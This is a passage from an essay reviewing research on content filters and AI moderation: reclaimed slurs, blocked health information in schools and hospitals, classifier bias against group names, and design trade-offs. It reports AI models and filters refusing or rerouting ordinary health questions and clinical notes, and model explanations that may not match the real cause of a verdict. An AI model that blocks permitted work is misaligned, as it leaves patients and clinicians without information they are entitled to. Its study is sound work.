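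The case for removing every slur is stronger in live chat. Shukla and colleagues mention the "hate raids" of 2021, in which attackers flooded the channels of Twitch streamers they had targeted for their identity. A streamer in the middle of a raid cannot weigh the context of each message, so a filter that removes every slur immediately is worth using even if it also removes a few greetings that contain reclaimed slurs.

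How many harmless messages a blocklist removes depends on who is in the chat. If a list blocked every sentence like those in Dorn's experiment, about 76 percent of the blocks would be correct when members of the group a slur targets wrote 10 percent of the sentences, but only 22 percent would be correct when they wrote 90 percent. The same list could therefore suit a public channel under attack but remove mostly harmless messages from a support group for transgender people. Dorn and colleagues chose sentences that might be harmless, so a larger share of the blocks would be correct in a real raid.

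A vendor that wanted to allow reclaimed uses would also have to decide whose judgement to follow. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), researchers asked members of the targeted groups to label 300 posts containing reclaimable slurs. When annotators had to say what type of reclamation, if any, a post showed, their agreement on posts with the N-word was only 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some annotators could not imagine a friendly reading of a post at all, and interviews linked such differences to the annotators' upbringing and communities.

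Dorn's annotators agreed much more often, giving the same rating to 83 percent of the sentences when they assumed an insider had written them. But there were only six annotators, all recruited through one organisation for queer people in AI, and the researchers dropped 88 sentences on which two annotators gave opposite answers. Dorn's annotators also knew which identity to assume, whereas those in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* had to guess, and attributed more than half of the posts to outsiders. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about who wrote a post, which members of a group chat would usually know but a stranger would not.

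People who want slurs hidden and people who want to use them do not always need the same filter. The owner of the Arabic Instagram account belonged to both groups, since trolls left abusive comments under posts that tried to reclaim the slurs trolls use. A blocklist that applied only to strangers' comments would have helped with the abuse without affecting the posts.

Another option is to let viewers filter chat for themselves. Twitch has a personal chat filter that covers messages with asterisks only on the screen of the viewer who turns it on. Someone who never wants to see the N-word can avoid it without deciding for the whole channel. But when Shukla and colleagues tried the filter on 200 messages, it seemed to make the same choices as AutoMod at maximum, so a viewer who turns it on to avoid slurs will probably also lose sentences like the one about LGBTQ people living freely. The filter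 also gives viewers no choice about messages that Twitch drops before they reach the chat.

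## What happens to health information?

A patient who has found a lump in her breast has to name the breast, whereas two friends who greet each other with a reclaimed slur could choose another word. Health vocabulary overlaps with most of what filters target. Sex education uses many of the same words as pornography, advice on safer injecting resembles talk about buying drugs, and a suicide helpline has to use the word "suicide". Filters against biological weapons add to the problem because a request to make a pathogen shares words with a question about whether cold sores are contagious, as Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues point out in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026).

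A study of prison history in medical records shows how often a word search finds the wrong thing. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record*, Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024) searched emergency department notes for words such as "jail", "parole" and "incarcerated", then read 1,000 of the matching notes. Only 559 contained evidence that the patient had ever been imprisoned. Some of the others described a relative's time in prison, or an "incarcerated hernia", a hernia that has become trapped. A blocklist matches words in the same way, although this study used them only to find notes.

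Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, tested how well individual words separate harmful medical requests from legitimate ones. They used a language model to write 1,743 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, and kept giveaway words such as "fake", "skip" and "illegally" out of both. A simple trained model that only weighed the words in each request classified 68 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A Google language model that read the whole request got 89 percent. The test was deliberately harder than real use, where harmful requests often contain giveaway words. But a blocklist is cruder than the simple model, because it can't weigh one word against another. The simple model did far better at finding private details such as names and record numbers, with 99.7 percent accuracy.

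### Stricter settings, fewer health pages

The best measurement of how often filters block health information is more than 20 years old. In December 2002 the medical journal JAMA published *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues. They tested filters from six companies at different levels of strictness, using web searches that included "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

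PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reports that the filters, at their loosest setting, blocked 1.4 percent of health sites and 87 percent of pornographic ones. At the intermediate setting, they blocked about 5 percent of health sites. At the strictest, they blocked 24 percent of health sites and 91 percent of pornographic ones. A library that moved from the loosest setting to the strictest would therefore block 4 more of every 100 pornographic sites and about 23 more of every 100 health sites.

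These products blocked websites on a vendor's list, whatever words a page contained, so the percentages don't apply to word matching. The result may also be explained by how the products worked, since a stricter setting probably blocked more categories of site, and categories other than pornography contain little pornography to catch.

Block rates for sexual health were much higher than the averages. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about one in ten non-pornographic results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the intermediate setting, they blocked 20 to 27 percent, depending on the term. The blocked pages included one on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and a government page on birth control, according to The Advocate's *Study* (2002).

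The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation that commissioned the research, argued in *See No Evil* (2002) that filters could block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, provided that nobody used the most restrictive settings. That is reasonable for health information as a whole, but harder to accept for a teenager searching for "safe sex", who would lose at least a fifth of the acceptable results at the intermediate setting.

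The strictness of the filter's setting mattered more than the choice of product. Resnick wanted schools and libraries to choose their settings through a "public and open process". That would have helped with the biggest source of error in 2002, but a library still wouldn't have known which sites were on the vendor's list. *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (Woznicki, 2002) reports that the organisations that published the blocked pages usually didn't know about the blocks either. Richardson suggested a single website where anyone could check whether filters blocked a health site. N2H2, one of the vendors, replied that it already offered a lookup service.

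Richardson also worried that the people least likely to have internet access at home were at highest risk of some of the medical problems they might need to read about. Her study tested software, so it couldn't show whether those people went without the information. In a separate Kaiser survey from 2001, nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said a filter had blocked them from a site that wasn't pornographic. The teenagers judged for themselves whether a site was pornographic, and the blocked sites were not necessarily about health.

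### The words Android left out

Unlike those filters, Android's keyboard is known to have used a word list, because people found it in the source code. In 2013 Wired reported that KitKat, then the latest version of Google's phone software, contained about 1,400 words that the keyboard would not suggest. They included "uterus", "lactation", "STI" and "Tampax", according to McDonough (2013), in *"Lactation" and "uterus" among Android's bizarre list of banned words*. When Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried to enter "condom" by sliding a finger across the keys, the keyboard produced "condition" or "confusion".

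The harm was small. Business Insider reported that the keyboard marked listed words as incorrect, but people could still type them and could turn the filter off. Someone writing to a doctor would lose a few seconds and perhaps feel that the word was improper.

Google's keyboard withheld "morphine", a word nurses need, but allowed "marijuana" and "bong". It also withheld "thud", "geek" and "LSAT", the American law school entrance test. Some sexual terms, including "coitus", were added to the list in the KitKat version. Google declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown. Withholding a suggestion is milder than deleting a page, and filtering C4 with Shutterstock's list deleted medical pages.

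### School filters

US schools that want subsidised internet access must keep students from seeing obscene or harmful images online. Many districts block much more, as The Markup found in *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024). Its reporters requested records from 26 districts and received them from 16, in 11 states. The records covered about 1.9 billion blocks in one month, though some blocked only an advertisement or an image on a page.

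Thirteen school districts disclosed the categories of the sites they blocked, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024). Eight blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine blocked sites labelled "health" or "health sites". Only Forsyth County in Georgia blocked none of these categories. Pornography and nudity were not among the ten most-blocked categories in any district.

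These figures don't describe American schools in general, because The Markup began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books, then added others, mainly ones that used a particular filter. The records also don't distinguish students from staff and visitors. For example, the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was listed as blocked, but school officials explained that the filter blocked it only for guests.

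As in 2002, most of the filtering depended on lists of sites. The vendor sorts websites into categories, and the district chooses which categories to block. Vendors treat the full contents of each category as proprietary, so the district doesn't know everything it will block. This is much like switching on a managed word list, except that the district can choose among named categories.

The names of filter categories can be misleading. Securly, a filter that more than 20,000 schools use, has a category called "sexual content" that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy but excludes pornography. An administrator who selected it to keep pornography off the network would block only the health and advocacy sites. Seattle's schools, which use Securly, had left that category unblocked.

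The Rockwood district in Missouri used another filter, ContentKeeper, to block a category called "human sexuality". Its records listed almost 50 sites for LGBTQ people under that label, none of which hosted pornographic images. One was the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention help to young LGBTQ people. After individual requests, Rockwood unblocked it for high school students but not for younger ones. Students could still open sites that oppose LGBTQ rights. The blocking was one-sided because the vendor had put the supportive sites in a category of their own, not because the filter was inaccurate.

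Most of the evidence about the effect on students comes from interviews. Maya Perez, a student in Fort Worth, Texas, was preparing a presentation on health care disparities and abortion access when "page after page was just blocked, blocked, blocked". She looked things up on her phone and typed notes into her school computer, which a student without a phone or mobile data couldn't do.

Surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, suggest that filtering hinders students more in high-poverty schools. In those schools, 62 percent of teachers said that filtering could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50 percent in schools with lower poverty rates. The question covered all schoolwork, not just health. The Markup's records show what the filters blocked, but not whether students found the information elsewhere.

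In July 2023 a student in Albuquerque, New Mexico, searched for "suicide prevention hotline" on a school laptop, and the district's filter blocked the search. *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* (2023) reports that the filter blocked more than a dozen attempts to reach mental health resources that night, including a search for "contact methods for suicide". The filter may have matched words in the searches, or it may have used a list of sites or a setting that the district had chosen. This is the most serious case here, but a dozen blocks would make almost no difference to a total of 1.9 billion, so a count of blocks reveals little about harm.

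### Clinical notes

AI services have also blocked text from hospital records, which describe injuries, abuse, sex and self-harm in plain terms. Where researchers have identified the cause, it has usually been a classifier or the model's own refusal. None of the AI cases described here can be traced to a word list, though a hidden list might explain some of those with an unknown cause. Most of the evidence about clinical notes comes from researchers who ran into problems while building something else.

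*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-4 to summarise patients' stays at a group of five London hospitals. Microsoft hosted the model, and its default moderation blocked prompts whose language it classified as violent until the team installed a custom configuration. Microsoft's default filters are trained classifiers, so a classifier almost certainly blocked these prompts. The paper doesn't report how many were blocked.

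Huang and colleagues sent 200 emergency department notes to GPT-4 through Microsoft's service, and the content filter blocked three, or 1.5 percent. With so few notes, the true rate for similar records could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.3 percent. The rate for ordinary notes might be lower, because all 200 were chosen for words about prison or arrest.

The team left the three notes out of its analysis. It could have deleted the offending passages and tried again, but those passages might have contained the evidence of imprisonment it was looking for. The study lost three data points, but a hospital using the same system to find former prisoners who needed follow-up care could miss the patients whose notes mentioned violence or self-harm.

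Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, distinguished blocks by the service's filter from refusals by the model. They used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, again through Microsoft, to answer patients' questions based on their hospital records. The filter blocked 11 cases without returning an answer, and the model replied to another eight with a refusal. Retrying usually got a case past the filter, but the refusals persisted, and all of them involved sensitive clinical content.

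That difference makes a word list that checked only the notes an unlikely cause, because it would stop the same hospital note every time. But the service also checks the model's answers, which can vary between attempts, so a list could catch a word in one answer that is missing from another. The 11 cases don't give a false-positive rate, because the team ran the same cases many times while testing different set-ups.

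Blocks on health information are easy to overlook. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check whether citations are genuine, found that a provider's content filter blocked some biomedical paper titles but none from the machine-learning literature. A test using only machine-learning papers would have missed this. The published data record each block as "Parse error: None", the same as an ordinary technical failure, so readers can't tell which failures were blocks. It is unclear from the available description whether the filter used a list or a classifier.

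The developers in these studies could change a setting, try again or drop a record. A doctor using a finished product might not be able to do any of these things, but the studies didn't measure effects on doctors or test dictation or captions. The masking filters described earlier could replace a dictated anatomical term with asterisks, but vendors' manuals don't show how often this happens in clinical notes.

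### Questions from patients

Researchers have more data on health questions than on clinical notes. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three trained classifiers on harmful and acceptable medical questions. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98 percent of the harmful questions. But Llama Guard also blocked 64 of the acceptable ones, or 6.4 percent, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 percent. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked almost no acceptable questions but caught only 46 percent of the harmful ones.

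The choice of product mattered a great deal here, whereas Richardson's team had found that the setting mattered more. ShieldGemma wrongly blocked about a fifth as many questions as Llama Guard while stopping nearly the same share of harmful ones. A deployer could therefore reduce wrongful blocks by choosing a better classifier, without letting through many more harmful requests.

Adiniaev and colleagues studied a much stricter system. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detected requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. During the four days when Fable 5 was first available, the researchers entered 500 questions, one at a time, from a collection of the public's health searches. Fable 5 rerouted 243 of them, or 48.6 percent.

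| Subject of question | Questions | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 89% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68% |
| Muscles and bones | 19 | 32% |
| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 33 | 27% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26% |

The numbers for each subject are too small to rank the subjects precisely, but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance. Sexual and reproductive health was again badly affected, this time by a filter built to prevent the misuse of biology.

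The classifier seemed to respond strongly to certain words. It rerouted 27 of the 30 questions containing "cancer" and all ten containing "spread". A blocklist with "cancer" on it would have caught all 30, but Fable 5 answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" and rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" It also rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but answered the same question about high blood pressure. It almost always answered questions about diagnosis or treatment. The researchers didn't reword questions systematically, so they can't separate the effect of a word from the effect of the subject.

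Anthropic had said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions were affected. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's is an average over every kind of use, and the rate for patients could be much higher. If one session in 20 consisted of a health question, rerouting half of those would add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

Rerouting is also much milder than blocking. Opus 4.8 may have answered the rerouted questions well, but the researchers didn't record its answers. They were more concerned about another 21 questions, which Fable 5 stopped answering partway through. A patient could see an alarming first sentence without the qualifications that would have followed.

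*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026. If that cut applied evenly to health questions, about 7 percent of them would still be rerouted, but it may have reduced blocking much more for some subjects than for others. The newer Fable 5.2 still uses classifiers and rerouting.

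Adiniaev's team put the same 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95. Fable 5 had rerouted only 25 of those. The study doesn't establish whether a filter or the model itself caused Gemini's refusals, but the small overlap suggests that a patient who gets no answer from one service has a good chance of getting an answer by trying another.

Evidence about drug use and LGBTQ health is much thinner. *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* asked four AI models how to use a wheel filter, a device that removes particles from a drug before injection. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered, while Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 gave short refusals that could have come from the model or a separate content filter. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused three of 21 medical prompts that mentioned an LGBTQ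 identity and none of 17 that didn't. Three refusals spread at random across those 38 prompts would all fall on ones that mentioned an LGBTQ identity about 16 percent of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

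## Do filters that read context treat these groups more fairly?

Critics of blocklists often want to replace them with a filter that reads the whole message. A list treats "gay" the same way in a threat and in a wedding announcement, while a trained classifier or a language model could in principle tell the two apart. Trained systems still rerouted the questions about ovarian cancer and flagged the harmless AAE tweets that Sap and colleagues studied. Reading context can reduce the number of mistakes, but the tests so far give little reason to expect the remaining mistakes to fall more evenly across groups.

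### Five filters for rent

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five filters that businesses can build into their products: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. The texts came from four collections, each balanced to be half hateful. Two of these, SBIC and ToxiGen, were also used in the Twitch audit. The other two were Civil Comments, which contains longer comments, and HateXplain, which contains short posts with mostly open abuse.

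The table gives the false-positive rates.

| Collection | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 7.5% | 58% | 20% | 17% | 3.3% |
| HateXplain | 44% | 77% | 61% | 41% | 42% |
| SBIC | 13% | 50% | 32% | 9% | 22% |
| ToxiGen | 7.2% | 39% | 16% | 5.6% | 1.2% |

Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the acceptable statements in ToxiGen, but it flagged so few statements overall that it also missed 75 percent of the hateful ones. Amazon's filter had a more impressive result on Civil Comments, where it missed only 8.1 percent of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the acceptable ones.

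All five filters did badly on HateXplain, where even the best wrongly flagged two in five acceptable posts. Short posts give a filter little context to read, and most chat messages are short too.

The rates for some groups were far worse. On ToxiGen, Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99 percent of acceptable statements, and it did worst on statements about Jewish people and disabled people. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones, about as many as a blocklist containing "Jewish" would have flagged.

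A deployer could not have fixed this by choosing a different threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on whether a filter gives hateful texts higher scores than acceptable ones, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. Google's service got 49 percent for Jewish people and 41 percent for disabled people. A language model wrote ToxiGen's statements, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with the collection's labels, but Google's rates were also the highest of the five on the three collections that people wrote.

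### A word list that nobody wrote

To find out whether group names caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues replaced a term for a majority group with a term for a minority and compared the scores. They used 34 pairs of terms in about 35,000 pairs of sentences, some built from templates and some taken from HateXplain. Nothing else in the sentence changed, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which sentences are hateful.

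Most minority terms raised the score, especially in harmless sentences. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. If a deployer blocks everything above 0.5, a rise of 0.24 would block any sentence that would otherwise score above 0.26. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score. The swaps affected OpenAI's service the least, and Amazon's reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews.

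Google's service wrongly flagged many statements about Muslims, yet swapping in terms for Muslims made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to related words such as "Islam", which the swaps did not test.

They then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to an error. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a sentence and records how the score changes. A word's contribution is the average change it makes across those combinations. A 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations, so the software tries only some of them.

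These are some of the words that did most to push acceptable texts over the line:

| Filter | Words behind false positives |
|---|---|
| Amazon | "homosexuality", "caucasian", "porn", "penis" |
| Google | "gay", "hindu", "mormon", "raped", "tax" |
| Microsoft | "gay", "breast", "arabic", "child", "holy" |
| OpenAI | "gay", "muslim", "chinese", "jews", "kill" |
| Perspective | "gay", "queer", "black", "terrorist", "loser" |

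The researchers ranked words by their average effect, so a word near the top may have caused only a few errors. Still, "gay" ranks high for four of the five filters, and "breast" caused errors in Microsoft's filter nearly 30 years after AOL removed the word from its blocklist.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and if a word appears mostly in examples labelled offensive, the classifier can score well by treating the word itself as offensive. It could learn to treat "breast" this way without anyone at Microsoft deciding that it should. In HateXplain, 85 percent of the sentences containing one of the neutral minority terms carried a hate label, so a classifier trained on them could easily learn to treat those terms as hateful.

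A filter trained this way works like an unwritten word list, but a less rigid one, because other words also affect the score. "Lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts and helped them pass the filter. Pleasant words don't have this effect on a blocklist, because a listed word triggers a match regardless of the words around it.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives. Neutral sentences that merely named a group accounted for 27 percent of Microsoft's errors, 20 percent of Amazon's and 6 percent of Perspective's. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10 percent of OpenAI's errors and none of Google's. These are shares of each filter's errors, and Google's filter made far more errors of other kinds, so the figures don't show that it handles reclaimed slurs better. The two researchers thought some of the false positives were actually hateful, including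 13 percent of Perspective's.

These results describe the filters as they were in 2024. Microsoft is retiring Content Moderator in favour of Content Safety, which Hartmann and colleagues did not test, and OpenAI has introduced a newer moderation model. Perspective is also being retired, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms replacing it with language models. Outsiders are therefore losing the filter they could study most easily, since Perspective came with more documentation than the other four, including advice on choosing a threshold.

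### Film plots and online comments

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, examined only wrongful flags. They tested Perspective, the Google and OpenAI services, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. The texts included about 544,000 short ones, such as online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones of the kind people might ask an AI to write. Most of the longer texts were summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13 (or the television equivalent) or milder, so they didn't have to judge each summary themselves.

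For each group they calculated

$$\text{speech suppression}=\frac{\text{false-positive rate for texts about the group}}{\text{false-positive rate for all texts}}$$

A value of 1 means a filter makes mistakes about the group at the average rate. For filters that return only a score, the researchers compared typical scores on acceptable texts instead. The next table shows results on the longer texts for the three filters with reported false-positive rates. The last column is roughly the product of the two before it.

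| Filter | Rate for all texts | Worst-affected group | Speech suppression | Rate for that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3% | Men | 5.05 | about 15% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 | about 14% |
| Claude | 8% | Men | 2.96 | about 25% |

Men came out worst, which few people would have predicted. The source of the texts may explain part of this result. Almost half of the longer texts about men (384 of 784) came from a collection that OpenAI assembled to test its own filter, compared with 13 percent of those about women. Film summaries are probably easier to classify than those test cases, so the texts about men may have been harder.

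The finding about religion is more convincing. Proebsting and colleagues used a statistical model to account for each text's length, the type of collection it came from and the other groups it mentioned. Every filter was still more likely to wrongly flag texts about non-Christian religions, or gave them higher scores. Most filters showed no such pattern for texts about straight people.

The reasons for the flags often followed stereotypes. The filters tended to mark texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. They marked texts about both gay and straight people as sexual.

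Google's figures have to be interpreted separately, because its service also labels ordinary topics such as health and religion, and the researchers used its highest score in any category. A high "Religion & Belief" score for a film about a Muslim family is correct, and it suppresses the text only if a deployer blocks that category.

Perspective did best. Its worst result was 1.58, for short texts about LGBT people. Its developers had worked on this kind of bias for years, which suggests that vendors can reduce it if they try. OpenAI also tried, with uneven results. It had trained its filter on template sentences with different identity terms inserted. On a similar set of templates, the filter's speech suppression was zero for most groups and 0.1 for non-Christian religions, but still 3.59 for LGBT people. Across all the short texts, the figure for non-Christian religions was 2.19. The training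 had in effect removed the bias for some groups in template sentences, but the improvement did not carry over fully to the sentences people actually write.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

A filter that reads context should at least recognize when a sentence containing a slur is friendly. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. Most of the sentences were hateful, but some took the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences hate scores of 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them 0.018 to 0.142.

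It isn't obvious which filter was right. Someone who uses a slur to say that a whole group is great is not reclaiming the word, and Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as disguised hate. But the test does show that whether such a sentence is removed can depend on which filter the deployer chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have treated it much as a blocklist does, while OpenAI's service would probably have let it through.

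Chance and Chang instead used the 300 real posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that members of the targeted groups had labelled. They tested four general language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective for comparison. They measured how well each of the eight newer systems agreed with the majority of the annotators, with 0 again meaning no better than chance. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For posts with the N-word, almost every score was below zero.

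About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's newer moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, much as a list of the three slurs would have done. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts, but platforms do reuse such models for other purposes.

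The basic test was somewhat unfair to the language models because the first prompt didn't tell them that each post's author belonged to the group, which the annotators had assumed when labelling. The second prompt did, and it also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Results improved for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model but got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat.

ShieldGemma received a different instruction, a policy line stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The filter therefore became more lenient towards both, and some of its improvement on reclaimed posts came with more missed abuse.

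The annotators' own disagreements limit how well any system could do on these posts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, and current models would probably be better at identifying a joke or a quotation. But they would still lack information about who was speaking unless the text or the deployer supplied it.

Giving a filter information about the speaker creates a new risk. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, stated outright or implied by dialect. Four language models sometimes reversed their classifications as a result, at rates that depended on the ethnicity. Larger models did so less often. A reversal makes sense if the text contains a slur that an insider could be reclaiming. Otherwise the filter is applying different rules to different speakers, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

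Scoring a post without considering who wrote it also introduces bias. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* compared Perspective's scores with what annotators would report as hate speech. For the N-word and a slur for gay men, the scores were closer to the annotators' answers when the annotators imagined an outsider had written the post, so Perspective was in effect treating most speakers as outsiders.

### What each design costs

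None of these studies ran a blocklist over the same texts, so they can't show how much any group would gain if a vendor replaced its list with a classifier. Deployers also have options between a blocklist and a classifier.

| Design | Speed | Money | Predictability | Explaining a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only | Immediate | Almost nothing | Same result until the list changes | Can name the word |
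| Classifier or language model only | Delays every message | One model call per message | Hard to predict for new wording | A score, or a written reason that may not be the real one |
| List, then a context check | Delays only messages with a listed word | One model call per match | Messages without a listed word always pass | Can name the word, but not exactly why the check upheld the block |
| Warning instead of a block | Immediate, but the writer has to respond | Almost nothing | Same as a list | The warning can name the word |
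| List with exceptions for each community | Immediate | Someone's time to set and review exceptions | Exact within a community, different between them | Can name the word and the local rule |

Checking the context of only the messages a list blocks takes far fewer model calls than checking every message. In the forum described earlier, a list blocked 100 abusive messages and 99 acceptable ones out of 10,000. Suppose a language model checks those 199 messages and releases 80 of the acceptable ones and 10 of the abusive ones. The forum now blocks 19 acceptable messages instead of 99, and it uses 199 model calls instead of 10,000.

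At the prices Hartmann and colleagues listed in their study, checking a million 100-character messages cost about $100 with Amazon, $400 with Microsoft and $500 with Google. Checking only the 2 percent that matched a list would have cost between $2 and $10. OpenAI's service and Perspective were free but limited how fast a customer could send messages. Perspective accepted one query a second, which is far too slow for a busy platform but enough for a forum with 50 messages a second if only 2 percent needed checking.

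Worked examples helped LLaMA 2 recognise reclaimed slurs in Dorn's experiment, but Fasching and Lelkes point out that examples lengthen every prompt, which makes them impractical for filtering large numbers of messages. A deployer that sends only one message in 50 to the model could use the savings to include them.

Speed matters most in live chat. Shukla and colleagues note that a filter there has very little time to decide. If the filter checks context only when a message contains a listed word, most messages appear at once and only the checked ones are delayed. A group that uses listed words ten times as often will therefore be delayed ten times as often.

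The check can also lower the error rate for both groups while increasing the ratio between them. Suppose a list blocks 10 percent of group A's acceptable messages and 1 percent of group B's. The language model handles group B's dialect better, so it releases 80 percent of group B's blocked messages but only half of group A's. The final rates are 5 percent for group A and 0.2 percent for group B. The gap has shrunk from 9 percentage points to 4.8, but group A's rate is now 25 times group B's instead of 10 times. Group A would presumably still prefer to have the check, though judged by the ratio alone, the filter has become much less fair. The check also does nothing about abuse that contains no listed word, which is the kind AutoMod mostly missed.

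With warnings, software doesn't have to work out what a speaker meant. It flags the word and lets the writer choose whether to post anyway. A woman asking about a mammogram can continue, but so can someone sending abuse, which makes warnings better suited to a health forum than to a channel during a hate raid. Warnings also become tiresome. If one in ten of a person's messages contains a listed word and she sends 50 a day, she will see five warnings a day and probably stop reading them.

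A platform can let the reader choose instead, for example by covering a word until someone clicks on it. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues for going further and transforming content to suit each reader rather than removing it. None of the tests above measured either kind of warning, so it is unclear how much abuse the warnings would prevent or which groups they would irritate most.

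A blocklist allows an exact exception for one community. If a support group for transgender people removes a slur from its own copy of the list, its members can use the word and nothing else changes. A language model can accept a local rule in ordinary English. *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation under changing rules, includes a prompt that instructs the model to judge text against a ruleset the user supplies and to permit speech by default. Such a rule is more flexible than deleting an entry because it can allow friendly uses of a word and still forbid hostile ones. But the mixed results of Chance and Chang's definitions suggest that a deployer should test the rule before relying on it.

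Someone also has to decide what the exception should be. The annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* disagreed with one another, so a vendor can't ask a few Black users which words to allow and treat their answer as the view of Black users in general. A group chat of 12 friends can decide for itself which words to allow.

Language models can explain a block in full sentences, but the reason they give may not be what caused the verdict. After Chance and Chang added their definitions, the models used words from those definitions to justify both "reclaimed" and "derogatory" verdicts. Different models also gave very similar reasons for different verdicts. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes most explanations from such systems as either written after the fact or focused on individual words. A user may find such an explanation more satisfying than being shown a matched word, but has less reason to believe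 it.

Once a vendor discloses a blocklist and its matching rules, anyone can read them and learn every word that could trigger a block. Reading Copilot's 1,170 entries would take less than an afternoon. Hartmann and colleagues needed more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft's service, to estimate which words mattered most to five trained filters. This gave them only a ranking, and publishing the filters' internal numbers would not have given an ordinary reader a complete account of how the filters work.

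## Why do vendors keep lists secret, and do the reasons hold?

Vendors can argue that a published list would help people get abuse past the filter. Google gave this reason after The Markup exposed the hidden list in its advertising tool. According to BusinessGhana's *Google updates YouTube ad targeting terms to remove hate speech*, Google does not disclose how it develops its enforcement tools because bad actors could use the information to get around its rules. Few vendors explain even that much. Other reasons for secrecy are easier to find among charities, social networks and insurers than among companies that sell profanity filters.

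### Would publication help abusers?

Governments and businesses make the same argument about many kinds of automated decision. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, describe American tax officials who hide the scores they use to choose returns for audit, and credit bureaus that expect borrowers to cheat if they learn how scoring works. Cofone and Strandburg think such fears are overblown as a blanket argument against disclosure. They propose asking how closely the measured feature tracks what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change that feature, and whether changing it leads to a wrong decision.

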